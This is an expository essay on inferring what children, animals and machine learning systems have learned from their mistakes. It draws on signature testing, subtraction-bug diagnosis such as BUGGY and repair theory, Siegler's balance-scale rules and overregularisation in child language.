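# What mistakes reveal about understanding in people, animals and machine learning systems

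## What it means to infer a concept from behaviour

Teachers, psychologists and computer scientists often want to know what a child, an animal or a machine learning system has learned, but they cannot observe this directly. Many of them therefore study the learner's mistakes, asking which wrong answers occur, how regularly, and what rule would produce them. D'Amato and Van Sant (1988), in *The Person Concept in Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, trained capuchin monkeys to tell slides of people from other slides, and all seven monkeys could also do this with slides they had never seen. But the monkeys' errors led the two psychologists to doubt whether the monkeys had used a concept of a person to sort the slides.

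A *learner* here is any person, animal or trained system whose responses depend on past examples. A *concept* is an internal representation that guides how a learner sorts or uses things, including things it has never encountered. Rote memory doesn't qualify because it doesn't extend to new cases. If a pigeon has memorised forty photographs one by one, what it has stored would not help it sort a forty-first.

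A *systematic error* is a wrong response that recurs predictably and fits a definite faulty rule, as when a two-year-old calls every four-legged animal a dog. A *slip* is a wrong response that comes from a lapse in carrying out a rule the learner does have, as when a father who knows his children well calls one by the other's name. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action the person did not intend, and places its origin somewhere between the intention and the movement. That definition works for adults, who can say what they meant to do. A pigeon can't, so researchers who study animals and machines rely on the pattern of the errors, and treat errors that no single rule predicts as slips or noise. The pattern is a weaker guide than the intention because slips can also recur predictably, as when the father mixes up the same two names every morning.

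### Sorting correctly and having the concept

When a researcher reports that a learner can sort Xs from everything else, she may mean only that the sorting was correct, that an internal representation produced the sorting, or, more strongly, that the learner has the concept X. Discussions of animal minds easily shift between these claims, but correct sorting alone does not establish the second or third.

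The philosopher Colin Allen and the zoologist Marc Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, give the example of a distributor, the part of an older petrol engine that sends current to each spark plug in turn. A person can learn to pick distributors out of a pile of engine parts by their shape, with no idea of what a distributor does. A representation guides this correct sorting and will go on guiding it when new distributors of the familiar shape arrive, so on the definition above this person does have a concept, but it is the concept of a certain shape. Only an unusual part reveals the difference between this person and a mechanic who knows the function. The mechanic can accept a distributor that looks nothing like the others, and may reject a dummy that looks exactly right, while the person who goes by shape will get both wrong.

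Saying that a representation does the sorting is a substantive claim, even if nobody claims more. Pohl et al. (2026) restate neuroscientists' practice in terms of information theory and distinguish four criteria for a representation. Their example is the fusiform face area, a patch of the brain that responds to faces. Its activity should change when a face appears (sensitivity), change for little else (specificity), stay the same when the lighting or position of the face varies (invariance), and supply information that other processes can use (functionality). The garage sorter's inner state could meet all four criteria and still represent only a shape.

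Allen and Hauser distinguish recognising an X from recognising something *as* an X. Recognising an X requires only sorting Xs correctly from other things, perhaps by a property that happens to accompany Xs wherever the learner has been. Their starkest example is the ant *Pogonomyrmex barbatus*, whose workers carry dead nestmates to the refuse pile. They quote the biologist E. O. Wilson, who found that the workers do the same with almost any object daubed with oleic acid, a chemical produced by decay, including live nestmates. In an ordinary nest only corpses smell that way, so the ants sort the dead from the living very well, and their reliance on the smell becomes apparent only when an unusual object leads them into error.

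A learner can be fooled and still have the concept, however. A good replica can fool an expert, and Allen and Hauser themselves deny that errors on objects outside a learner's normal experience are enough to refute a claim about its mind. They argue that a learner with a concept should be able to use what it learns in one situation to change its behaviour in others, and to revise what it counts as evidence. For example, people once treated a missing pulse as proof of death. They stopped doing so after resuscitation was introduced, but they kept their concept of death.

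To look for the same flexibility in animals, Allen and Hauser proposed using a hidden loudspeaker to play a vervet monkey the recorded distress call of her own infant some days after its death. If she starts to search, she may think the infant is missing. If she goes on feeding, she may have registered that it is dead, or she may not have heard or recognised the call. Allen and Hauser concede that her lack of response alone cannot show which. They also apply their requirements only to concepts such as *tree*, *person* or *distributor*. Having the concept *red* or *square* may involve little more than sorting things by appearance.

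### One behaviour, many possible processes

The silent vervet is an example of the *many-to-one problem*, which is that many different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. The problem arises even when an animal performs perfectly, as pigeons can in a task called matching-to-sample. The bird sees a sample figure, then a comparison figure on either side of it, and gets food for pecking the one that matches. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, describe three ways to solve the task, each of which earns food on every trial. With two figures, A and B, and the sample in the middle, there are only four possible displays (AAB, BAA, BBA and ABB), so a bird can learn which side to peck for each display as a whole. It can also learn two separate rules, to peck A when the sample is A and to peck B when the sample is B. Or it can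 learn to peck whichever figure is the same as the sample, which requires a concept of sameness.

Experimenters separate these possibilities with a *transfer test*, which uses new examples to show whether learning extends beyond the training set. For example, a bird trained on a circle and a line then sees red and green. If it has learned sameness, it should do about as well as before; if it has learned displays or links, it may need as many trials as it did the first time. Real results tend to fall in between. Colombo and Scarf imagine an animal that took 500 trials to learn the original task and 50 to learn the new one, and think most people would credit it with the concept. They are less sure about an animal that needed 100 trials for the new task, and there is no agreed threshold.

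The new examples must also be new to the animal, which can be hard to arrange. In one experiment, pigeons trained on red and green did reasonably well on yellow and blue. But pigeons treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, so they could succeed by responding as they had during training.

The solution a pigeon adopts depends partly on its training. Colombo and Scarf report that pigeons transferred about as well as monkeys once experimenters trained them with three figures instead of two and made them peck the sample twenty times before the choices appeared. Three figures give twelve displays instead of four, which makes it much harder to learn the displays one by one. Colombo and Scarf still warn that similar graphs do not imply similar processes.

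Philosophers use the term underdetermination when the evidence fits more than one hypothesis. Researchers who study animals have long argued over this problem, because a critic can nearly always explain a clever performance by associative learning, the gradual strengthening of links between stimuli, actions and rewards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* cites the complaint that critics can find such an explanation after the fact for every experimental outcome. If that is right, another successful performance will not settle the dispute.

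### Success testing and signature testing

In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (2022), Alex Taylor, Amalia Bastos, Rachael Brown and Colin Allen blame the deadlock on *success testing*, which judges a learner by whether it solves the task. They recommend *signature testing*, which judges a learner by its characteristic errors, biases and limits. Too many hypotheses predict success, but they are less likely to predict the same failures. In signature testing, a hypothesis has to explain the whole pattern of performance, including the failures, and a signature is more useful the more rival hypotheses it rules out.

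Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues (2016), in *How Insightful Is ‘Insight’?*, had already used an error this way. New Caledonian crows that have learned to push down a platform with their beaks to release food will sometimes, without further training, drop a stone onto it through a tube. A crow might do this because it understands that the platform needs force and that heavy falling objects supply it. Or it might have learned only that the platform gives way on contact, and use the stone to make contact. Under either account, the crow would succeed as long as every stone was heavy enough. The experimenters therefore laid out colour-coded blocks: 15-gram blocks, which worked, and 1-gram blocks, which did not.

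Only two of the twelve crows dropped any blocks. One dropped a single light block and gave up. The other dropped 22 light blocks and 12 heavy ones over ten trials. A crow that understood force should prefer heavy blocks, and neither bird showed that preference.

To check whether crows can tell the blocks apart, the experimenters taught stone dropping to the eleven birds that had not completed the test and offered them the same choice. These birds picked up a heavy block first on 125 of 140 trials, so crows can detect the difference and act on it. Neilands and colleagues conclude that the innovating birds did not attend to weight, and that what had looked like insight does not require attention to weight. The logic is good, but the sample is very small. One bird made nearly all the drops in the original test, and she was not among the eleven in the follow-up.

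A signature can also appear in correct answers. Monkeys and pigeons can both learn to press five items in a fixed order, A to E. Colombo and Scarf report that when monkeys then see only two of the items, they take longer to reach the second the more list items lie between the pair. This suggests that they run through the missing items mentally. Pigeons given the same test show no such delay. The times come only from correct trials, on which a measure of success could not distinguish the two species.

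Some claims for signature testing go further than its logic supports. In the conference abstract *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence*, Taylor (2015) held that signatures make it possible to demonstrate whether a human and an animal truly think in the same way. But a signature rules out only the mechanisms that do not predict it, so every mechanism that does predict it remains possible, including any that nobody has thought of yet. A researcher who dislikes what an error implies can also always blame the test. When chimpanzees failed some early tests of whether they understand what others can see, researchers attributed some of the failures to artificial or poorly designed experiments and kept the hypothesis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Later work with better controls can justify such an explanation, but when the failure occurs it is hard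 to tell whether the explanation is justified or merely convenient.

### Where a network's errors can come from

An image network is a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers. Engineers feed in a photograph that a person has labelled "dog", compare the output with the label, and adjust all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have brought the output closer. They repeat this over a large collection of photographs. The procedure favours any feature that predicts the label. If most of the dogs in the collection stand on grass, the network may come to rely on grass. Engineers call this a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but is not part of the intended concept. Oleic acid plays the same role for the ants. Other errors come from wrong labels, or from regularities in the pixels that people would not notice. Inspecting the network does not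 quickly reveal the cause of an error, because the network typically represents a picture as a string of numbers with no particular biological meaning, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. Once training ends, an image network normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time, so its errors are not momentary slips like a person's, though they may still fit no rule that anyone can state.

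Developers train a language model by cutting an enormous body of text into short pieces, having the model predict each piece from the ones before it, and adjusting its parameters after every prediction. They then usually train it further on examples of good answers, and by reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely when people or automatic checks rate them highly. Each stage can introduce errors. The text contains people's misconceptions, so a model can repeat a popular mistake without any of the experiences that lead people to make it. When a question is worded like a familiar one but differs slightly, the model can give the familiar question's answer. Ratings can favour an answer that only sounds right. And because a model commonly picks each next piece partly at random, it can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly another, which looks like a human slip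 but isn't caused by a lapse of attention.

### The confusion matrix

To compare errors, a researcher needs a record of which wrong answers the learner gave. The standard record is a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the learner gives each label to items in each true category. For example, two image networks, A and B, might each sort 100 photographs of dogs, 100 of wolves and 100 of cats.

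| Photograph shows | A answers dog | A answers wolf | A answers cat | B answers dog | B answers wolf | B answers cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 80 | 18 | 2 | 80 | 2 | 18 |
| Wolf | 19 | 80 | 1 | 1 | 98 | 1 |
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 98 | 19 | 1 | 80 |

Each network gets 258 of the 300 photographs right, or 86 per cent, so a test that counts only successes would not distinguish them. But A mixes up dogs and wolves, which have similar bodies, while B mixes up dogs and cats, which people tend to photograph indoors. A's errors fit a rule about the animal's shape, and B's fit a rule about its surroundings. Both sets of errors fit other rules too. A could be going by fur or muzzle length, for example. A photograph of a wolf on a sofa would help to separate surroundings from shape, but separating shape from fur would take further pictures. The counts also pool all the photographs in a category,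 so two networks with identical counts could still misclassify entirely different dogs.

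## Why a wrong answer can say more than a right one

Networks A and B got equally many photographs right, so an engineer who wanted to know what each had learned would have to look at their mistakes. The reasoning behind this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Rival concepts agree on most ordinary cases, so a learner with a wrong concept often answers correctly.
2. They disagree on some cases, and there a learner with a wrong concept gives a predictable wrong answer.
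3. The errors that the learner makes match the predictions of one rival concept.
4. No other source of error predicts them as well.
5. So the learner probably has that concept.

The conclusion includes the word "probably" because it could be false even if all the premises were true. The errors support the concept only to the extent that it predicts them better than the alternatives do. This is easiest to see in school arithmetic, where each rule gives an exact answer.

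### Three subtraction problems

A pupil who works out 47 − 23 and writes 24 may be using the correct procedure, or she may be following a faulty rule and taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. Both methods give 24, so her teacher cannot tell from the answer which one she used. On 52 − 38, a pupil using the correct procedure borrows a ten and gets 14, while a pupil following the faulty rule takes 2 from 8 and 3 from 5 and gets 26.

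Suppose a pupil with the faulty rule writes 26 with probability 0.9, allowing for slips, and a pupil who guesses among 100 possible answers writes it with probability 0.01. A pupil with the rule is then 90 times as likely to write 26 as one who guesses, a figure statisticians call the likelihood ratio. The teacher multiplies this ratio by the odds she gave the rule before she saw the answer. If she had thought a guess ten times as likely as the rule, the odds are now 9 to 1 in favour of the rule, but if she had thought a guess 900 times as likely, they are still 10 to 1 against it.

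Even a pupil who isn't guessing and knows how to borrow may write 26 because she forgets to do so. If she forgets on 3 per cent of problems, the answer 26 is only 30 times as likely from a pupil who follows the faulty rule as from one who can borrow, and a teacher who believes that nearly all her pupils can borrow may remain undecided. The teacher could then set 63 − 27, for which the correct answer is 36 and the faulty rule gives 44. An answer of 44 would raise the ratio to 900 to 1, provided that one slip does not make the next more likely.

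The teacher still would not know which faulty rule the pupil has. A pupil who reverses the digits only in the units column, and borrows normally everywhere else, would also answer 26 to 52 − 38. The teacher could tell the two apart by setting 427 − 183. A pupil who reverses digits in every column answers 364, because she takes 2 from 8 in the tens. A pupil who reverses them only in the units gets the correct answer, 244, because the larger units digit is already on top.

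| Problem | Correct procedure | Smaller from larger in every column | Smaller from larger in the units only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 − 23 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 52 − 38 | 14 | 26 | 26 |
| 427 − 183 | 244 | 364 | 244 |
| 432 − 187 | 245 | 355 | 255 |

A teacher who had all three possibilities in mind from the start could have set 432 − 187 and separated them with one question.

### Choosing items on which the rules disagree

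An answer is informative when the rival rules predict different answers to that item, so a right answer can be evidence too. When a pupil who wrote 26 for 52 − 38 goes on to write 244 for 427 − 183, her second answer is correct, and it counts heavily against the every-column rule. But an error may be worthless as evidence. If she writes 25 for 47 − 23, she has probably miscounted, and pupils with any of the three rules may miscount equally often.

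Errors are often better evidence than correct answers, because many different processes can produce the same correct answer. A pupil who writes 14 for 52 − 38 may have borrowed a ten, remembered the answer or copied it from her neighbour, while far fewer processes lead to 26.

Wrong rules also give the right answer on many items in ordinary tests. In *Psychometric Approach to Error Analysis on Response Patterns of Achievement Tests*, Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and colleagues (1980) gave 127 eighth graders a 64-item test on adding and subtracting positive and negative numbers. They call a right answer reached by a wrong rule a "false correct". They found that in some cases as many as 27 of the 64 answers were false corrects, so a pupil could get about 40 per cent of the test right without using a correct method.

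Tatsuoka and colleagues also show that several errors together can identify a student's rule even if each is ambiguous alone. They imagine a student who answers +11 to −5 + 6. The student has evidently added 5 and 6, but the plus sign has three possible explanations: the student may have taken the sign of the larger number, taken the sign of the second number, or written a plus out of habit. The student then answers +16 to 7 + −9. This plus could be the sign of the smaller number, the sign of the first number, or the same habit. Only the habit of always writing a plus explains both answers. It also predicts the student's third answer, +7 for −3 + −4.

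Experimenters who study animals have to build such items themselves. *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* describes how the comparative psychologist Amanda Seed and her colleagues gave rooks a transparent tube that contained food, a working trap and a harmless decoy. Seven of eight birds learned to get the food out, and all seven then solved a second tube with a different kind of decoy. They might have understood how traps work, or they might have learned to avoid a hole with a black disc at the bottom, a rule that worked in both tubes. Their success, like the answer 24 to 47 − 23, fit both explanations. The experimenters then made two more tubes that the birds could not solve by relying on a single visual cue, and only one of the seven, Guillem, solved both. The other six birds' failure is evidence against a general understanding of traps. It would support the disc rule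 in particular only if their wrong moves also matched what that rule predicts.

### Open answers and multiple choice

The ratio of 90 to 1 assumes that the pupil has 100 answers to guess from. If the teacher prints four options beside 52 − 38, such as 14, 24, 26 and 90, a guesser picks 26 with probability 0.25 and the ratio falls to 3.6 to 1. The teacher would need four such questions to learn more than she did from one open answer. With two options, as when a pigeon chooses between a left and a right key, the ratio is 1.8 to 1 and she would need eight questions.

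Multiple choice also limits which errors can appear. A pupil whose rule gives 36 will not find it among the options and has to guess or start again, so the teacher can detect only the faulty rules she foresaw. If she knows the common ones and writes an option for each, the format can still work well, and it is much quicker to mark.

Larger answers are even less likely to match a rule by chance. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and builds a new grid cell by cell. They looked for short computer programs that would reproduce people's wrong grids exactly. A program is very unlikely to match a whole grid by chance, but they typically found two different programs for each wrong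 grid they could reproduce, so an open answer narrows the possible rules, but not always to one.

A grid with many cells also gives the solver many chances to slip. *ARCANA* (2026), which presents a benchmark of abstract reasoning, describes an answer in which the language model Gemini 3 Pro had apparently found the right rule but shifted the upper part of a tower of cups one column to the right. In the rows of numbers that encode the grid, the error is one extra zero in each of the first 13 rows. People also make slips on these grids, such as clicking the wrong cell, but they would be unlikely to cut a cup tower in two, because the result looks obviously wrong. A researcher who blamed the shifted tower on a faulty rule would misjudge what the model had worked out.

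### Which premise each objection attacks

Premise 1 fails for a test made up entirely of items on which the likely rival explanations predict different answers, and success on such a test is good evidence. But developers of machine learning systems often test them on examples drawn from the same source as the training examples. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* cites an argument by Geirhos and colleagues that no test of this kind can distinguish a system that knows how to solve the problem from one that relies on a shortcut, since the shortcut will usually work on the test as well.

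Premise 2 holds only if the researcher can tell which answers are wrong. This is easy in subtraction. But when solvers have to infer a puzzle's rule, an answer marked wrong may follow from a different rule that fits every example they saw. LeGris and colleagues estimate that this is true of 1.7 per cent of the wrong attempts they could reproduce.

An objection to premise 3 is that learners may not follow any one rule for long. When Tatsuoka and colleagues gave a computerised test to 180 seventh graders, quite a few switched rules, sometimes from the right one to a wrong one. The team concedes that no method will easily diagnose the errors of a student who uses a different rule on every problem.

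Premise 3 is also too easy to satisfy if the researcher chooses the rule after seeing the errors, because with enough candidate rules, at least one will fit any given short list of mistakes. In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) therefore infer a rule from some sums and use it to predict the answers to others. One of their examples is a pupil who adds 328 and 917 and gets 1345. He correctly carries a 1 from the units to the tens, but then adds it again in the hundreds. They suggest that a child who keeps track of the carry on his fingers might forget to fold the finger back. They infer this rule from five sums, and it predicts the answers 1361 and 700 to two new ones. Brown and VanLehn report that Brown's group later used a program called BUGGY, and a successor to it, to diagnose errors in the work of thousands of students.

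Most objections are to premise 4, because an error can have many other causes, including slips, confusing instructions and lack of interest. *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* describes a study in which two hundred pheasant chicks tried three foraging tasks. Chicks that did well on one task did not consistently do well on the others, which suggested that motivation had affected the results more than ability had.

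However, a rival explanation has to predict the errors, and many rivals only allow for them. Another pupil studied by Brown and colleagues wrote down the digit he should have carried, and forgot the units digit, whenever a column came to ten or more. For much of the school year, his teacher thought he made arithmetic errors at random. Given a word problem about a family's car journey, the boy correctly worked out that he had to add 2975 and 1828, but answered 3191. The teacher saw only this answer and decided the boy had trouble with word problems too. That explanation allows for almost any wrong number, whereas the boy's rule gives exactly 3191: 5 + 8 is 13, so he writes 1; 7 + 2 is 9; 9 + 8 is 17, so he writes 1 again; and 2 + 1 is 3.

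The same distinction bears on a dispute over whether animals attribute thoughts and perceptions to others. Halina (2015) reports in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology* that sceptics argue an experiment's results do not support this ability if they can be explained without it. On the likelihood reasoning, this is too strong. The results favour neither explanation if both predict them equally well, but an alternative that is merely compatible with the results reduces their support for the ability only to the extent that it made them likely.

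But a ratio of 90 to 1 compares only two hypotheses, and the true explanation may be a third. Some researchers rule out simple associative learning and then conclude that an animal reasons as people do, which Taylor and colleagues call the "not-A-then-B error". We could make the same error about Guillem, the rook that solved all four tubes. He can't have relied on one visual cue throughout, but *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* points out that a powerful enough form of associative learning could also explain his success. A bird that spends much of its youth handling objects could learn by association that solid things don't pass through one another and that unsupported things fall.

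As a remedy, the paper recommends considering more hypotheses and collecting more kinds of errors. Razavi, in *Old ideas, new twist*, doubts that signature testing can overcome the stronger version of the many-to-one problem. If two mechanisms produced the same errors and successes on every possible item, no choice of items could distinguish them.

### From one learner to another

A teacher who works out a pupil's rule from ten subtractions and uses it to predict the eleventh relies only on that pupil's record. If she takes a new pupil's answer of 26 as a sign of the faulty rule because it was one in last year's class, she must also assume that the new pupil and last year's class share the same range of possible misunderstandings. That assumption can be false even between groups of schoolchildren. Tatsuoka and colleagues found that students who had learned signed numbers by different teaching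 methods made quite different types of error, and they doubted that any single map of the steps in a calculation could account for them all.

Right answers from a new kind of learner are evidence of understanding only if we can assume that it goes wrong in roughly the ways people do. A short subtraction test works for children because teachers know roughly how children go wrong and can include problems that expose those mistakes. There are about four thousand subtractions of one two-digit number from another that do not give a negative result. No child is likely to memorise them all, but a computer can easily store the answers. It could then pass any test made up of such problems without having a procedure for borrowing, and teachers would not have thought to guard against that. Researchers have since stated the assumption formally to say when a test designed for people is also valid for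 a language model.

A researcher who cannot assume a shared range of misunderstandings might still describe errors in terms that apply to any learner. *Mistakes as Epistemic Signatures*, a 2026 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, explores whether one typology could cover every kind of artificial or biological agent and every subject. It starts from the familiar point that people and AI systems can be similarly accurate without having similar knowledge, and adds that a coarse measure of errors can also hide differences. One such measure, error consistency, is how much two learners agree on which items they get right and wrong, beyond what their accuracies predict. It ignores what the wrong answers were. If one pupil writes 26 for 52 − 38 and another adds the numbers and writes 90, they count as agreeing on that item because both are wrong.

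*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) has a narrower classification that covers only language models. It uses a language model to sort errors from many tests into categories, and finds that different families of models have distinct patterns of error. *Getting it Wrong* (2025) has a broader classification that covers all of life, including bacteria and antibodies, and argues that an organism can make a mistake without being able to reflect on what it does.

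A shared list of error types could help with premise 4 by reminding researchers of explanations they might otherwise overlook. But two learners who make the same type of error may still follow different rules. Both faulty subtraction rules, for example, would probably fall under "failure to borrow".

*Mistakes as Epistemic Signatures* also cautions that comparing errors alone could give a partial picture, and recommends looking at an agent's behaviour more broadly. The subtraction problems support this advice. On 52 − 38 and 427 − 183, the pupil who reverses digits only in the units column makes one error, 26, which fits both faulty rules. Her correct answer to the second problem, 244, counts against the every-column rule, but a researcher who collected only mistakes would have discarded it.

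## Faulty rules recovered from the errors of children and students

In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) aimed to model all of a pupil's answers on an arithmetic test, both right and wrong, and to explain the pupil's mistakes as well as identify them. Their program, BUGGY, represents a skill as a *procedural network*. Subtraction, for example, uses smaller procedures such as borrowing and finding the difference between two digits, and borrowing uses even smaller ones. To model a misunderstanding, the program replaces one of these procedures with a faulty variant, or *bug*, and works through the test with the altered network. A researcher can then compare the predicted answer to each problem with the pupil's answer.

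VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, gives the example of a pupil who answers 78 to 306 − 138, where the correct answer is 168. She goes wrong when she has to borrow and the next column has a zero on top. She correctly takes one from the hundreds, but leaves the zero as it is instead of changing it to a nine. In the units she gets 16 − 8 = 8, and the hundreds digit drops from 3 to 2. In the tens she now has to take 3 from 0, so she borrows from the hundreds again and gets 10 − 3 = 7, which leaves 1 − 1 = 0 in the hundreds. If she follows the same faulty rule on other problems, she will answer 98 to 305 − 117, instead of 188, and will get 315 − 117 right. A teacher who thought she had trouble with zeros could predict that she would miss the first of these problems, but not that she would answer 98.

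The same pupil answers 24 to 34 − 14 and 244 to 251 − 47, which this bug does not explain. VanLehn adds a second bug, in which the pupil writes the digit itself instead of zero when the two digits in a column are equal. Because the bugs predict exact answers, it is easy to see that the second, taken literally, would also change her answer to 306 − 138. After she has borrowed twice, the hundreds column has a 1 above a 1, so the bug would have her write another 1 and get 178. The second bug therefore needs an exception, perhaps for the leftmost column.

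A bug can turn up in more than one skill. The boy whose teacher thought his errors were random wrote down the digit he should have carried in multiplication as well as addition. Brown and colleagues report that in 68 × 46 he worked out that 8 × 6 is 48 and wrote down the 4. Yet he correctly answered 17 + 8, which also requires carrying. They suspect that he did easy additions by another method, possibly by counting up on his fingers. If so, he did have the faulty rule but didn't use it for every addition.

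Researchers using DEBUGGY, the automated successor to BUGGY, had found 76 subtraction bugs by 1983, according to VanLehn. Similar studies found 68 bugs in adding fractions and 57 in sums with positive and negative numbers. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) accept a bug only if it generates a pupil's answers to an entire test, so a chance match is unlikely. But a pupil who changes methods partway through a test gets no diagnosis.

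*Errors in Children's Subtraction* models the skill differently, as a collection of separate rules for what to do in a given situation. The model makes errors when it lacks a rule or has an extra one that belongs to another kind of sum. Such changes account for about two-thirds of the errors that 10-year-olds made in a set of more than 1,500 problems, excluding errors of number fact such as 7 − 2 = 4. The rest could be slips or come from rules that nobody has thought of. The model also explains more simply the errors that Brown and Burton had analysed, so a good match to the errors does not settle how a pupil's mind stores the procedure.

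### Why pupils' bugs change

VanLehn reports that pupils' bugs appear and disappear over short periods, often without any teaching in between, and sometimes in the middle of a test. Brown and VanLehn admit that they reacted to the first signs of this with "shock and disbelief", because they had compared pupils' bugs to those in computer programs, which stay until someone removes them, and so had assumed that pupils' bugs were stable too.

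Their *repair theory* explains many bugs as improvised fixes that pupils make when they get stuck. VanLehn (1985), in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, imagines a pupil who has not yet learned to borrow from zero and meets 305 − 109. She needs ten more units, so she tries to take one from the tens digit, but it is zero. A computer would halt, but she looks for a way to carry on. If she skips the step, she answers 206. If she takes the one from the hundreds instead, she answers 106. (The correct answer is 196.) A teacher who saw these answers on different days would record two bugs, although the pupil has worked around a single gap in her knowledge in two ways. VanLehn concludes that the seemingly changing faulty procedure exists only "in the eye of the observer".

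Repairs can also explain why a pupil might answer 26 to 52 − 38. A pupil who has never learned to borrow gets stuck when she has to take 8 from 2. She may swap the two digits, which gives 26, or reason that if she had two apples and somebody took eight, she would have none left, which gives 20. She may also leave the column blank or abandon the problem. The answer 26 is therefore better evidence that she cannot borrow than that she believes in subtracting the smaller digit from the larger.

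Repair theory lets pupils improvise, but it limits which bugs can replace one another, because a pupil switches only between repairs for the same sticking point. A pupil who answers 206 to 305 − 109 on Tuesday may well answer 106 on Thursday. Under the theory, she should not switch to 296, the answer of a pupil who turns the zero into a nine and forgets to take anything from the hundreds. That pupil never gets stuck, so she makes no repairs.

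In 1980 Brown and VanLehn had only anecdotal evidence for switches of this kind between tests, and a few examples within a single test that they had found by hand. *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* reports that VanLehn's 1982 study confirmed many of the theory's predictions, including the switches. In his 1983 report, VanLehn counts it as an early success that the theory predicted the switches before anyone had observed them. That order is less certain because the 1980 paper already mentions data suggesting that bugs were switching.

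Repair theory does not explain how the gaps in a pupil's procedure arise. Some exist only because researchers test pupils on problems their teachers have not yet covered. Others seem to come from the examples in the lessons. VanLehn points out that every subtraction curriculum he knows introduces borrowing with two-column problems such as 65 − 19, where the column next to the units is also the leftmost column. A pupil who concludes that you always borrow from the leftmost column will answer 166 to 365 − 109, instead of 256. In a sample of 375 students with bugs, six had this one. Borrowing from the leftmost column is a shortcut, like the grass in photographs of dogs, because it works on every example in the early lessons.

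### The balance scale

Schools teach subtraction step by step, so a researcher can look for faulty rules among small changes to the correct procedure. The psychologist Robert Siegler studied a problem for which most children have never learned a procedure. For the experiments in *Three Aspects of Cognitive Development* (1976), he put metal weights on evenly spaced pegs on either side of a beam's pivot while a support held the beam still. He then asked children which side would go down, or whether the beam would balance, once he took the support away. To answer correctly every time, a child has to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the pivot and compare the two products.

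Siegler proposed that children go through four rules. With Rule 1, a child compares only the number of weights. With Rule 2, she also looks at distance, but only if the weights are equal. With Rule 3, she always considers both, but does not know how to combine them when one side has more weight and the other has its weights further out. With Rule 4, she multiplies weight by distance on each side and compares the results. All four rules give the right answer when the two sides are identical or differ only in weight, so Siegler also used four kinds of problem on which the rules disagree. The table gives an invented example of each.

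| Left side | Right side | Correct answer | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weights on peg 4 | 2 weights on peg 2 | Left | Balance | Left | Left | Left |
| 4 weights on peg 2 | 1 weight on peg 4 | Left | Left | Left | Guess | Left |
| 3 weights on peg 1 | 2 weights on peg 4 | Right | Left | Left | Guess | Right |
| 2 weights on peg 2 | 1 weight on peg 4 | Balance | Left | Left | Guess | Balance |

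On problems like the one in the second row, children who know more about balance should do worse. A five-year-old who uses Rule 1 will get every one right, because the side with more weight does go down. A teenager who uses Rule 3 should get only about a third right, because she is guessing among three answers. Siegler found the decline he had predicted. The youngest children solved most of these problems and the oldest only about half. A theory that children simply get better with age would predict an improvement instead.

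He gave 30 problems each to 120 children and teenagers aged 5 to 17, and about nine in ten of them gave answers that fitted one of the rules. A child who guesses among the three possible answers has a 1 in 3 chance of matching the prediction of Rule 1 on any one problem, but only a 1 in 729 chance of matching it on six in a row.

Siegler also showed that children who make the same errors can differ in what they are ready to learn. He took five-year-olds and eight-year-olds who all used Rule 1 and showed them the outcomes of problems where weight and distance conflict. Many of the older children moved on to a better rule, but the younger ones did not. When he asked children to reproduce an arrangement of weights from memory, the younger ones tended to get the number of weights right and the distances wrong. Once he had taught them to notice distance, they too learned from the conflict problems.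 The errors on the original test showed which rule both groups used, but not that only the older children were taking in the distances.

Rule 3 has weaker support than the others because it predicts no particular answer to a conflict problem. Wilkening and Anderson (1982) argued in *Comparison of Two Rule-Assessment Methodologies for Studying Cognitive Development and Knowledge Structure* that Siegler's method could misclassify a child who combines weight and distance in another way, such as adding them. Such a child would get the first three problems in the table right. On the last, she would compare 2 + 2 with 1 + 4 and wrongly choose the right-hand side. Her mixed results could look like muddling through, although she was following a definite rule. To detect that rule, an experimenter would have to include problems on which adding and multiplying give different answers, and record which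 wrong answer she chose.

### "Goed" and "breaked"

Children learning English often say "goed" and "breaked", giving irregular verbs the regular ending. Linguists call this *overregularisation*. Adults almost never say "breaked", so a child is unlikely to have copied it, and many psychologists took such errors as proof that she had learned a rule for forming the past tense. A child who says "walked", by contrast, may be repeating a word she has heard.

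Jean Berko showed in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958) that correct answers can also be evidence that children follow rules, if the words are new. She showed children a drawing of an imaginary creature, told them it was a "wug", and asked what two of them would be called. Most children said "wugs", a plural they could not have remembered because Berko had made up the word.

The order in which the errors appear also seemed to be evidence that children use a rule. Many children first say "broke", later begin to say "breaked" as well, and eventually stop making the error. Psychologists call this pattern U-shaped, because accuracy falls before it recovers. The usual explanation is that children first memorise individual words, then discover the rule and apply it too widely, and finally learn the exceptions.

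Marcus, Pinker and colleagues (1992), in *Overregularization in Language Acquisition*, checked this account against 11,521 irregular past-tense forms from the everyday speech of 83 children. They confirmed that children go through a long period without errors before making their first. But the U-shaped curve was very shallow. The median rate of overregularisation was 2.5 per cent and stayed roughly constant from the age of two into the school years. One boy, Abe, reached 24 per cent, but the errors never outnumbered the correct forms.

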